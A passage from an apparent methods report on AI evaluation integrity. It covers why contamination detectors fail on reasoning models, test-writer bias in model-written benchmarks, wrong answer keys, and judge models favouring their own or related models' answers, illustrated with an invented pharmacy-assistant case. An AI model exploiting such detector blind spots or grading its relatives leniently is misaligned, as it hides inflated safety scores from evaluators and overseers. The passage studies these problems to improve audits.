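Here m is the number of test items, and e is the gap between the detector's average scores for seen and unseen items, in standard deviations. The constant corresponds to a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection. With 250 items and a gap of half a standard deviation, α is about 31%. If the model had seen only 10% of the items, the audit would need roughly 2,500 items. Shihab and colleagues found the formula unreliable for small samples and recommend simulating the audit in advance. They also found word-for-word exposure easier to detect than paraphrases, so an audit tuned on exact copies will look more sensitive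 to paraphrases than it is.

### Why detectors fail on reasoning models

Contamination is even harder to detect in models that write out long reasoning before they answer. Most detectors assume that a contaminated model has memorised the test items and will be more confident on them than on similar items it didn't see. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* that this assumption often fails. Reinforcement learning after the contamination can shrink the difference in confidence while leaving most of the inflated score in place. When a model that already reasons well learns from worked solutions to test questions, its confidence also rises on similar questions it never saw. In that case, nearly all the detectors did little better than chance.

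This fits the MuSR results, where training on half the benchmark helped just as much on the other half. If a model learns how to solve a type of question, comparing its confidence on seen and unseen examples of that type will reveal very little about which ones it was trained on.

Contamination during reinforcement learning may show up in a model's accuracy rather than its loss. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) found that after two passes of supervised fine-tuning on test items, loss alone was enough to rank a seen item as more familiar than an unseen one about 91% of the time. After reinforcement learning on the items, the losses for seen and unseen items were almost the same, but the model answered 17.0% of the seen items correctly and 8.8% of the unseen ones. That difference is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 16 points, and an outsider would not know which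 items the model had seen.

A negative result from a detector should therefore carry little weight in a safety claim about a closed reasoning model. It is better to ask the developer to run the search and publish the number of matches, the judge it used, the similarity cut-off and a sample of the decisions. An evaluator can make the results more credible by giving the developer new test questions, with reworded versions to plant in a copy of the data, and asking how many of the planted versions the search finds. Heron's developer could search all 50,000 answers this way at little cost.

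If the developer refuses, the remaining option is to write new questions and keep them private until the test. They should differ from the public benchmark in type as well as wording, since training on duplicates can also raise a model's scores on new questions of the same type. For Heron, practising pharmacists could write the questions from recent cases, which would also avoid the bias a model might introduce if it wrote them.

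## Testing whether a benchmark favours the model that wrote it

Heron's evaluators asked Osprey 2 to write some of the questions because questions written by pharmacists are slow and expensive to produce. Osprey 2 may find its own questions easier than other models do, and Heron may share this advantage because it learned from Osprey 1. Test-writer bias is the advantage a model gains on a test because it, or a related model, wrote the test. Evaluators cannot detect this bias from a single high score, since the model might simply be good or the test easy.

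### The crossed design

To tell these explanations apart, the investigator has several models each write a test from the same instructions, then gives every test to every model. The investigator compares each model's score on its own test with the score expected from the test's difficulty and the model's scores on the other tests.

In this invented example, Plover and Wren are unrelated to the Ospreys and to each other. The scores are percentages.

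| Tested model | Osprey 2's test | Plover's test | Wren's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osprey 2 | 90 | 78 | 76 |
| Plover | 80 | 79 | 70 |
| Wren | 76 | 68 | 75 |
| Heron | 84 | 73 | 71 |

Osprey 2 scores 90 on its own test and averages 77 on the other two, a raw advantage of 13 points. But Plover also scores 10 points higher on Osprey 2's test than on Wren's, and Wren scores 8 points higher on it than on Plover's. Osprey 2's test is therefore about 9 points easier than the others, so Osprey 2 should score about 77 + 9 = 86 on it. The test's estimated bias towards Osprey 2 is the remaining 4 points. The calculation ignores Plover's and Wren's scores on their own tests because those may include the same kind of bias.

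Raw scores can also understate bias. Plover and Wren have raw advantages of only 4 and 3 points, but they wrote harder tests, and the same calculation puts their biases at 7 and 9 points.

The investigator can apply the same method to Heron, although it wrote no test. Heron averages 72 on Plover's and Wren's tests, so it should score about 81 on Osprey 2's. It scores 84, and the extra 3 points estimate how much Heron gains because its relative, Osprey 2, wrote the questions. The investigator must exclude Heron when estimating how easy Osprey 2's test is, because Heron's score on that test may be too high.

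The tests need to be large. With 200 questions in each, the standard error of Osprey 2's 4-point bias is about 4.3 points, so the bias could easily be chance. With 2,000 questions in each, the standard error falls to about 1.4 points. These figures treat the models' answers as independent. Models tend to miss the same questions, which would make the estimate somewhat more precise. The calculation also assumes that an easier test raises every model's score by the same number of points. This assumption fails near 100%, where strong models' scores have little room to rise.

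### Separating the writer from the grader

Xu and colleagues ran a crossed experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. Each model wrote 200 texts per language pair, and all three translated them. To remove the effect of difficulty, Xu and colleagues ranked the three translations of each text, since a hard text can lower every score without changing the order. They then calculated:

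bias = a model's average rank on its own benchmark − its average rank on the other models' benchmarks

Rank 1 is the best, so a negative number means a model does better on its own benchmark. The table shows averages for translation into English from Bemba, Aymara, Luo and Kurdish.

| What the model did | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the texts, while a separate translation metric graded | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
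| Graded translations of human-written texts | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |
| Wrote the texts and graded | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound. All three models did produce more bias when they both wrote and graded than when they only wrote. But for Gemini and GPT, grading alone produced more bias than doing both. The two biases therefore do not simply add together, although the comparison is not exact because the grading experiment used different texts.

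When each model did both jobs, it ranked itself first.

| Who built the benchmark | Gemini's average rank | GPT's average rank | Claude's average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 1.22 | 1.53 | 1.56 |
| GPT | 1.51 | 1.22 | 1.78 |
| Claude | 1.46 | 1.51 | 1.12 |

Claude came first on its own benchmark and last on the other two. Its bias is 1.12 minus the average of 1.56 and 1.78, or −0.55. A company that used one of these benchmarks to choose a translator would have chosen the model that built that benchmark.

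The formula probably overstates each model's bias, because the other two benchmarks are biased as well. If GPT's benchmark raises GPT's rank, it can lower Gemini's, which makes Gemini's ranking of itself look more generous than it is. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they measure self-preference relative to the other models, not to a ground truth.

Part of the writing bias comes from poor text. In Bemba and Aymara, 22.3% of Gemini's texts were badly repetitive, compared with 5.8% of GPT's and none of Claude's. Gemini was better than the others at repairing its own repetitive text. In one Aymara passage about mobile phones, it wrote the same word dozens of times, then translated the passage into normal English. Claude's large combined bias must have another cause, probably its grading, since its writing bias was the smallest of the three.

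Asking the model to write a reference answer along with each text increased the bias. Gemini's error score on its own Bemba texts fell from 8.49 to 2.73 when it also wrote reference translations, apparently because it avoided texts that it could not translate well. When Xu and colleagues kept the 50 most varied of the 200 texts instead of the 50 most alike, the writing bias shrank from −0.240 to −0.170 for Gemini and from −0.296 to −0.195 for GPT, and it disappeared for Claude. But when Claude also graded, its bias on the varied texts was still −0.600.

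Bias was much smaller when the models wrote in English, at no more than 0.15 in either direction for translation into Bemba or Aymara. In another experiment with open-ended chatbot prompts, Gemini and Claude showed almost no bias in English or Korean. GPT's bias stayed near −0.2 in English, Korean and Bemba, so poor command of a language cannot fully explain it. Heron's evaluators could expect less bias from English questions, but they would still have to measure it.

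### Mistakes in the answer key

In tests with an answer key, the key can matter more than the questions. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, had seven models write tests of mathematics and language understanding, and gave every test to all seven. They measured bias in two steps:

relative score = a model's accuracy ÷ the average accuracy of a set of reference models on the same test

bias = relative score on the model's own test − relative score on a human-written benchmark

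For example, a model that scores 66% on its own test, where the reference models average 60%, has a relative score of 1.10. If it is exactly average on the human-written benchmark, its bias is 0.10. The seven models had an average bias of 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding.

This method depends on an uncontaminated human-written benchmark. Some models, including QwQ-32B, did relatively worse on nearly every model-written test than on the human-written one. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to contamination, and the contamination detector ConStat flagged those models. But ConStat also compares results on synthetic and human-written tests, so its result largely repeats the original observation. The crossed design avoids this problem because it needs no human-written benchmark.

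Yuan and colleagues then tried to isolate three sources of the bias.

| Source | How they isolated it | Mathematics | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | The model reworded human-written questions and kept the human key | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Choice of questions | The model wrote the questions, and OpenAI's o3-mini reworded and answered them in place of a person | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Wrong answers in the key | The model wrote a new key for human-written questions | 0.092 | 0.055 |

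The three sources add up to more than the total bias, so they must overlap, but wrong answers in the key are clearly the largest source. If a model puts a mistake in the key and repeats it when it takes the test, it gets a mark that a model with the right answer loses.

The mathematics behind this is short. Suppose that model A gives answer y with probability p(y), and model B gives it with probability q(y). If A writes the key and then takes the test, the chance that the two answers match is the sum of p(y)² over all answers. If B takes A's test, the chance is the sum of p(y)q(y). Averaged over the two models, the advantage of having written the key is

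½ Σ (p(y) − q(y))²

which is never negative. If A chooses between two answers with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and B with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, they match their own keys 63% of the time on average and each other's keys 38% of the time. Which answer is correct makes no difference.

The formula also suggests that a close relative of the writer shares most of its advantage, because the writer gains less over a model whose answers are closer to its own. Yuan and colleagues studied seven models, including relatives such as GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They report a bias for every pair of writer and tested model, but average it only for models on their own tests. If Osprey 2 wrote an answer key, Heron would probably benefit from any mistakes in it that Heron had also learned from Osprey 1.

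### Pooling several writers

Yuan and colleagues propose four remedies. The models that write the tests combine their lists of topics, reword one another's questions, and revise their answer keys after receiving the other models' answers. The evaluators then pool the tests, giving more weight to those whose results agree with the pooled results. The table shows the average bias and, in brackets, the correlation between the results and those of a human-written benchmark.

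| Version of the test | Mathematics | Language | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.121 (0.79) | 0.080 (0.68) | 0.110 (0.65) |
| Shared topics, rewording and revised keys | 0.100 (0.84) | 0.052 (0.71) | 0.093 (0.66) |
| The same, with tests pooled equally | 0.022 (0.92) | 0.008 (0.80) | 0.018 (0.78) |
| The same, with weighted pooling | 0.014 (0.94) | 0.001 (0.83) | 0.005 (0.81) |

Pooling accounted for most of the reduction in bias, largely through dilution. The questions themselves were no less biased than before, but each pool had between three and seven writers, so a model had written only about a fifth of the questions it was tested on. Equal pooling cut the bias to between a seventh and a fifth of its previous size.

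Dilution works less well when the writers are related. Three of the seven writers were Qwen models: Qwen-Plus, QwQ-32B and one that DeepSeek had trained on its own model's outputs. Two more were GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. A Qwen model that took the pooled test could therefore face questions from three related models. The weighting could make this worse, because related writers may agree with one another due to their shared lineage and so earn more weight than they should. Heron's evaluators should include at most one Osprey model among the writers.

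### Two families, two tests

A full crossed design takes a lot of work, so a benchmark's developers may settle for a smaller check. *Sci2Pol* (Wu, Furnas and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for turning scientific papers into policy briefs. In one task, a model decides whether a paper supports each of 850 claims written by OpenAI's o3. To see whether this favoured OpenAI's GPT-4o, the researchers had DeepSeek-R1 write another version and tested GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 on both.

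| Tested model | o3's version | DeepSeek-R1's version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.61 | 86.93 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.97 | 89.00 |

DeepSeek-V3 scored higher on both versions, and both models scored 10 to 12 points lower on DeepSeek-R1's version than on o3's. Wu and colleagues conclude that o3's questions are easier overall and that circularity does not affect their benchmark. The check is useful because it tests models related to the question writers rather than the writers themselves. It also makes a large bias towards models from the same family unlikely.

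The comparison cannot rule out a small bias towards models from the test writer's own family. DeepSeek-V3's lead over GPT-4o grew from 0.36 points on o3's version to 2.07 on DeepSeek-R1's, as we would expect if there were such a bias. The difference of 1.71 points is about one standard error, so it could well be chance. Even a clear difference would be hard to interpret, because two tested models and two tests give only the sum of the two families' biases. GPT-4o might gain from o3's questions, DeepSeek-V3 might gain from DeepSeek-R1's, or both. Adding a third model from an unrelated family, and a test written by that model or a relative, would make it possible to separate the biases.

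The scores on o3's version are also too close to 100% to compare in points. GPT-4o made 35% more errors than DeepSeek-V3 on o3's version, but only 19% more on DeepSeek-R1's. By this measure, DeepSeek-V3's advantage was smaller on the test written by its relative, DeepSeek-R1, so two reasonable calculations give opposite results.

Wrong labels may explain part of the drop on DeepSeek-R1's version. Political scientists reviewed all of o3's claims and corrected three, but Wu and colleagues don't mention a similar review of DeepSeek-R1's claims.

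In another check, Wu and colleagues replaced o3 with MiniMax-M2 as the writer for two other tasks, and every model's score changed by less than one point. However, o3 had written reference text for only 20 of the 85 items in each task, so a 3-point bias on those items would move the overall score by 0.7 points.

*SHELF* (Bommarito, 2026) also found no consistent family advantage. Twenty-five models wrote its 62,899 documents on assigned subjects, and four models tried to identify those subjects. The four ranged from 5.3 points less accurate to 2.7 points more accurate on documents from their own family than on the rest. The correct labels came from the writing model's instructions, so that model could not add its own mistakes to the answer key. This may be why the advantage was so inconsistent, given how much wrong keys mattered in Yuan and colleagues' experiments.

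Bommarito compared raw accuracy, so differences in the difficulty of each writer's material could hide a bias or create a false one. The dataset includes 18,345 documents that 15 models wrote from a common set of specifications, which would be ideal for a crossed analysis.

### Tests that are easier for everyone

A model-written test can be too easy without favouring any model. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had language models write new versions of two reading tests, one on negation and one on quantities. The new items often met the original guidelines and cost far less than human-written ones, but were easier for language models.

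SHELF shows one way this can happen. Within the first 200 words, 19.1% of its documents contain the name of their subject category, compared with 6.1% of passages from human-written books. Bommarito deleted words that gave away the labels and compared the effect with that of deleting the same number of random words. Deleting the giveaway words lowered scores by about 3.4 points on SHELF and 1.2 on the books.

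The order of the models was more reliable than their scores. SHELF's rankings had a correlation of 0.87 with those from the books and 0.77 with those from real library records. A model-written test may therefore be good enough for choosing between two assistants, but a safety claim usually depends on the score itself. Heron might answer 95% of Osprey 2's questions safely but do worse on questions from real patients, even if Osprey 2's questions give it no special advantage.

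The crossed design will not detect this if models wrote all the tests. The investigator should add a human-written test as another column in the table, preferably one that none of the models could have trained on.

### When the scoring list also shaped the training data

A benchmark can favour a model even when no model wrote the test. In Han's study of Korean dialects, the program that generated the training data could produce every word on the scoring list. The model was therefore trained on exactly the features the metric counted, even though no test items had leaked.

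Han measured how much of the benefit of real dialect data the synthetic data reproduced:

recovery = (score after synthetic training − score before) ÷ (score after real-data training − score before)

The best synthetic model reached 119.3% recovery on a measure of whether the dialect words belonged to the right region, which made synthetic data look better than real data. But when Han compared the model's sentences with human-written dialect, recovery was 72.4%.

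To see how strongly the overlap affected the score, Han defined coverage as the share of words on the scoring list that the training rules could produce. The original list had 100% coverage. Han then made 200 new lists at each of several coverage levels and used them to rescore how much dialect the same saved outputs contained.

| Coverage of the scoring list | Median recovery |
|---|---|
| 0% | −54.8% |
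| 25% | −0.9% |
| 50% | 32.8% |
| 75% | 58.6% |
| 100% | 84.8% |

The model and its sentences stayed the same, so the whole change came from the choice of words to count. The trend is clear, but the exact values at low coverage are unreliable. At 0%, most lists gave a recovery between −191% and 10%, because even training on real data raised the score only slightly. A negative figure means that the model used fewer of the listed words than before training.

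In Han's retraining experiment, recovery collapsed on words withheld from the rules, which supports the same conclusion. The comparison was not perfectly controlled, because the two training sets shared only about two-thirds of their source sentences. The collapse also reflects a real weakness, since the model had not learned dialect words missing from its rules, but a score based on those words does not measure dialect ability in general.

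Heron's developer could run a similar check on the drug table. Before generating any training data, it would remove a fifth of the drug pairs from the table, then test Heron on those pairs separately. The answer key should come from a different reference source, because otherwise an answer that matched an error in the table would be marked correct.

### Writers, tested models and judges from different companies

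Developers sometimes argue that a benchmark cannot be circular because different companies made the models involved. Naser, Bani Awwad and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark*, which presents 57,750 engineering questions with reference answers. They say that the model that wrote the benchmark, the tested models and the judges "share no training pipeline".

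| Role | Models |
|---|---|
| Wrote the questions and reference answers | GPT-5 Mini |
| Checked a 10% sample | GPT-5.1 |
| Took the test | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3.1, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and two Llama models |
| Graded the answers | GPT-4.1 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Mistral Small 3 |

OpenAI models fill every role, and Anthropic and Mistral each have both a tested model and a judge. GPT-5, from the same family as the writer, came first with 4.48 out of 5, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 at 4.31 and DeepSeek V3.1 at 4.30. GPT-5 may well be the best of the seven at engineering, but we can't tell from the benchmark how much of its lead comes from being related to the writer. Even using different companies' models for each role would not guarantee independence, since models often learn from other companies' models.

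Using three judges helps with bias in grading. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the strictest and Mistral Small 3 the most lenient, but each judge was about equally strict with all seven models, so a strong preference for its own company's model is unlikely. However, all three judges saw the same reference answers from GPT-5 Mini, so averaging their scores cannot remove a bias that comes from those answers.

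Yuan and colleagues found that wrong reference answers were the main source of the advantage a model had on a benchmark it wrote. This contradicts Naser and colleagues' argument that errors in the reference answers affect all models equally and so do not distort the ranking. A model that makes the same mistakes as GPT-5 Mini would lose fewer marks for them.

To estimate how many reference answers are wrong, Naser and colleagues looked for questions on which the strongest models scored 3 or lower. They found that 1.7% of questions met this criterion and treat this as an upper limit on the error rate. But the true rate could be higher, because the method misses errors when the strong models make the same mistake as GPT-5 Mini and so get high scores.

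A better check would be fairly easy because GPT-5 Mini wrote each question to a specification that gives the field, topic, task type and difficulty. A Claude model and a DeepSeek model could each write a few thousand questions and reference answers to the same specifications. The crossed calculation would then show how much of GPT-5's 0.17-point lead depends on which model wrote the test.

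## Testing whether a judge favours students of its relatives

Even if pharmacists wrote all the questions, Osprey 2 would still grade the answers, and preference leakage could make it too generous to Heron. The main evidence for this bias comes from a study by Li and colleagues, released in 2025 and published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. They trained students on the outputs of competing teachers, then used the teachers as judges.

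### Teachers that judge their own students

GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts from the public UltraFeedback collection. Li and colleagues fine-tuned two base models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, on each set of answers, which gave three students per base model. They started from pre-trained versions because chat versions might already have been trained on another teacher's answers. They compared the students in pairs on two benchmarks of open-ended questions, Arena-Hard (500 questions) and AlpacaEval 2.0 (805 questions). For each question, a judge chose the better of the two students' answers.

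The two students in a pair have the same starting weights and were trained on the same prompts, so they differ only in which teacher wrote their training answers. If one teacher writes better answers, both judges should prefer that teacher's student. If each judge favours its own student more than the other judge does, quality alone cannot explain the difference.

The preference leakage score measures this disagreement. For each student, the investigator calculates

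relative lift = (win rate from its own teacher − average win rate from the two judges) ÷ average win rate from the two judges

and the score is the mean of the two students' relative lifts. Here is an invented example.

| | Judge A | Judge B | Average | Relative lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student A's win rate | 60% | 45% | 52.5% | 7.5 ÷ 52.5 = 14.3% |
| Student B's win rate | 40% | 55% | 47.5% | 7.5 ÷ 47.5 = 15.8% |

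The score is about 15%. When there are no ties, the formula simplifies to d ÷ 4a(1 − a), where d is the gap between the two judges' win rates for student A and a is their average. If the students are evenly matched, 4a(1 − a) is close to 1, so the score is roughly the number of points by which the win rate moves when the judge changes. That gap reflects both judges' favouritism, so if the true win rate is halfway between theirs, each judge adds only 7.5 points rather than 15. Scores from even and lopsided pairs are not comparable, because the same 15-point gap would give a score of 23% if student A won 80% of comparisons on average.

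The table shows the scores averaged over both benchmarks, including pairs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Li and colleagues added later.

| Teachers, also used as judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| GPT-4o and Claude | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| Gemini and Claude | 11.8% | 14.8% |
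| Llama and Claude | −3.5% | 0.9% |

Some of these gaps are large enough to change which student wins. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o gave its own Mistral student 55.1% of the wins against Gemini's student, while Gemini gave the same GPT-4o student 36.8%. Repeating the Mistral experiments changed the scores very little, but rewording the judge's instructions raised the Arena-Hard score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 28.7% to 38.7%. The evidence that the bias exists is therefore much stronger than the evidence for its exact size.

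### What a score near zero means

The score detects only disagreement between the judges, so it is zero when both have the same bias. Suppose people would split their votes evenly between two students, but both judges give student A 60%. The score would be zero even though both judges overrate A by 10 percentage points. Both judges could also overrate both students, for example if the judges rate bulleted lists highly and the students use them often. The students are compared only with each other, so this bias would show up only in comparisons with a third model.

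The near-zero score for GPT-4o and Llama therefore does not prove that either judge is fair, because either both judged this pair fairly or both leaned the same way. If GPT-4o had favoured its own student and Llama had been neutral, they would have disagreed and the score would have been positive. A preference shared by all the models cannot fully explain the low Llama scores, because Llama also scored near zero with Claude, while GPT-4o and Claude clearly disagreed with each other.

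A high score does not identify which judge is wrong. To find out, Li and colleagues had three people compare the students' answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions. Relative to the annotators' majority verdicts, Gemini was the most biased towards its students, followed by GPT-4o and then Llama. This order is tentative because, with only 100 questions, each win rate has a standard error of about five percentage points.

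### How kinship and training affect the score

Li and colleagues then varied the relation between teacher and judge. To save money, they did this only with the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini.

| Relation between judge and teacher | Average score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance: the teacher is itself a student of the judge, and reuses the same prompts | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, with new prompts | 22.3% |
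| Same family and series (GPT-4 Turbo judges for GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro for Gemini 1.5 Flash) | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series (GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro judge) | 2.8% |

The inheritance result matters most for lineage tracing. The judge's habits passed through one Mistral model into another, and most of the bias remained after the extra step. If a company trained a new assistant on Heron's answers, Osprey 1 could be a biased judge of it even though the company had never used Osprey 1. An investigator should therefore also check which models' outputs the teacher was trained on.

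The drop to 2.8% is harder to interpret because GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro are older, weaker models. A judge that makes more random mistakes gives win rates closer to 50% for every pair, which lowers the score however closely it is related to the students. Osprey 2 is the successor to Heron's teacher, so 8.9% may be the best available guide to its bias, but that figure comes from a single pair of students and could be far off for Heron.

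The score also differed greatly by training method. It was 23.6% after supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's answers and 5.2% after preference training. In the preference experiment, the students first learned from human-written answers, and the teacher then only ranked pairs of answers. The two experiments therefore differ in both the training method and whether the teacher supplied any text, and the second difference may matter more. Showing the student four of the teacher's answers in the prompt, without training it, gave a score of −2.7%.

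Developers often mix one teacher's answers with other data. Li and colleagues tried mixtures in which 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the examples came from the teacher and the rest from people or other models. The score rose with the teacher's share, with no clear threshold below which the bias disappeared. A developer who used a judge's relative to generate a tenth of the training data should still test for leakage.

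Leakage also varied by type of question, with mathematics producing the least and writing and programming producing more. Among the themes in the judges' stated reasons, completeness showed relatively little leakage, while fairness and responsibility, which includes whether an answer considers risks and consequences, showed more. This is bad news for Heron's evaluators, because a medicines safety test measures something close to whether an answer considers risks.

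### Style and recognition

To find the cause, Li and colleagues had another model, Qwen3-8B, rewrite the students' answers, removing one kind of feature at a time while keeping the meaning. They used Gemini 2.0 in place of Gemini 1.5, which was no longer available.

| Answers shown to the judges | GPT and Gemini | Llama and Gemini | GPT and Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.5% | 18.8% | 2.3% |
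| Style removed | 9.0% | 14.6% | 3.3% |
| Format removed | 9.8% | 14.5% | 1.9% |
| Wording changed | 11.2% | 18.2% | 2.4% |

Removing style or format roughly halved the score for GPT and Gemini, which supports the idea that judges reward inherited surface features. But changing the wording also cut it by more than a third. Having the same model rewrite two students' answers makes them more alike, and a rewrite meant to change only the wording may also alter the style. A control in which Qwen3-8B rewrote the answers in their original style would have shown how much of the drop came from rewriting itself.

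Soumik's *Judging the Judges* (2026), a different paper from the medical study with the same short title, also points to style. It compared four kinds of bias in five judges and found that style bias was the largest. The judges mostly favoured answers with headings and lists over plain prose. If a teacher passes on a format that its relatives reward this strongly, its students can gain from the format alone, without resembling the teacher in subtler ways.

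The judges did not seem able to recognise their students' answers. When asked whether one of their students had written a given answer, they were right 41.0% to 53.2% of the time. When they had to pick their student's answer from two, accuracy ranged from 29.8% to 52.0%. Li and colleagues describe this as close to guessing, though Llama's 29.8% is so far below 50% that it may have detected a real difference but misinterpreted it. BERT, a small classifier trained on labelled examples, identified which of the three teachers a student had learned from 82.4% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

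This comparison favours BERT, since the judges saw no labelled examples. It still shows that the students' text carries clear traces of their teachers. It also means that asking Osprey 2 to recognise Heron's answers would be a poor test of bias.

### Thin evidence from leaderboards

Li and colleagues also looked for leakage on a public leaderboard. AlpacaEval 2.0 uses a version of GPT-4 as its judge, while LMArena ranks models by human votes. Three Vicuna models, which were trained on OpenAI models' outputs, ranked on average 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval than on LMArena, and GPT-4 itself ranked one place higher.

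That is a total of four places for three models, among the 41 models on both leaderboards. The Vicuna models are closely related, so they hardly count as three independent cases. Differences between the two sets of questions, or between GPT-4's preferences and the voters', could easily move a model by one place. The controlled experiments are much better evidence.

### Self-preference and the merit objection

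The study grew out of research on self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) called it "self-enhancement bias" but had too little data to determine whether it existed. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 could often distinguish their own text from other text. As fine-tuning made models better at recognising their own text, their self-preference also increased. Preference leakage seems to work differently, since the judges in Li and colleagues' experiment favoured students they could not identify.

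A judge may prefer its own or related answers because they are better, since a strong model writes good answers and its students learn to do the same. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this with mathematics, factual questions and code, where a program can check the answers. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models. When only one of the two models got a question right, the researchers could tell whether the judge's preference was deserved.

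Much of this self-preference was deserved. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer to one of these mathematics problems, that answer was right 96.6% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other model's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because a strong model is rarely the one that is wrong. Suppose exactly one of two models is right on each of 100 problems, and the judge is right on 95. If it picks its own answer on all 95, and on 86% of the other five, then about 96% of the answers it picks from itself are right. An evaluator who only wants to rank models might accept this, but a safety evaluator is looking for the five problems the judge got wrong.

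Even the 86% may not be favouritism, because a judge that cannot solve a problem may choose a wrong answer whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On the factual questions, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a 62% chance of winning against a better answer, and gave other models' wrong answers about 43%. Only the 19-point difference depends on whose answer it was. Across all their experiments, this comparison removed 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, and about half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant.

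This is the best reply to the early self-preference research, but it does not refute preference leakage. Li and colleagues compared two judges on the same answers, so a better student cannot by itself produce a positive score. The judges could still differ for legitimate reasons, such as one being better at spotting factual errors. A judge that accepts wrong answers from every student is still a bad judge, but the cause is incompetence or errors it shares with other models rather than favouritism.

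Heron's evaluators could adapt Roytburg and colleagues' method. They would pair a pharmacist's safe answer first with an unsafe answer from Heron, then with an equally unsafe answer from an unrelated assistant. If Osprey 2 picked Heron's unsafe answer more often than the other assistant's, the difference would be favouritism that the quality of the answers could not justify. People would have to confirm that the two answers were equally unsafe, which takes more work than checking a sum.

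Questions with checkable answers separate merit from bias most cleanly, but they may understate the problem, since mathematics showed the least leakage. For open-ended advice, human labels are the better standard. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) used expert ratings of more than 5,000 answers to account for quality, and still found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers and those of other models in their families. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead used the majority verdict of three other models, which is cheaper than human labelling, but those models may be related to the models under test.

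### Measuring the bias for one tested model

An outside evaluator can rarely train new students, so it often can't compute the preference leakage score. It can instead compare how a judge rates its relatives with how it rates other models, but the difference reflects the quality of the answers as well as the judge's bias. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the resulting error can be. In that study, four families of open models judged one another's answers, and no model judged its own.

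The Qwen judge gave Qwen answers 62.0% support and other families' answers an average of 46.0%, an apparent bias of 16 points. The Yi judge gave Yi answers slightly less support than others, so it looked fair. Qwen's answers were the strongest of the four, though, and Yi's were the weakest. The other three judges gave Qwen 54.4% and Yi 42.1%. Compared with those figures, both judges gave their own family 7.6 points too much. The correct calculation keeps the tested model fixed and changes the judge:

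family lift = support from the related judge − average support from unrelated judges

Measured this way, all four families had a positive lift, between 3.4 and 8.4 points. Adding blind human labels to a statistical model hardly changed the family effect. However, the two annotators agreed on only about two-thirds of the items, so the labels could have missed smaller differences in quality.

When judges score each answer separately instead of choosing between two, the evaluator can use an unrelated assistant to correct for differences in strictness. In this invented example, the figures are the percentage of answers each judge marks safe.

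| | Osprey 2 | Unrelated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Heron | 82 | 75 |
| Unrelated assistant | 74 | 73 |

Osprey 2 is one point more lenient than the other judge towards the unrelated assistant and seven points more lenient towards Heron, so the estimated lift is six points. With 1,000 questions, the standard error is about 2.7 points if the verdicts are independent. Using more unrelated judges and assistants would make the estimate depend less on the quirks of any one model.

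Pharmacists should then label a random sample of the answers on which the two judges disagree. If they usually side with the unrelated judge, Osprey 2 is overrating Heron, but if they usually side with Osprey 2, it may be the better judge. They should also label some answers that both judges accepted, since both can make the same mistake.

A cooperative developer could run a stronger test by training a second copy of Heron's base model on the same 50,000 questions, but with answers from an unrelated teacher. This would be a smaller version of Li and colleagues' experiment, and the human labels would cover what their score misses.

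### Evidence from newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the student-training experiment with judges released in 2026. The newer studies use finished models, so they measure favouritism towards models from a judge's own company or family, not towards its students.

In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges compare 4,000 pairs of answers from nine 2025 models. People had already voted on each pair. The table shows how much more each judge favoured its own company's models than the voters did, relative to the same figure for other companies.

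| Judge | Extra support for its own company's models |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +19.3 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +17.3 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +12.9 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | −3.9 points (not significant) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −13.6 points |

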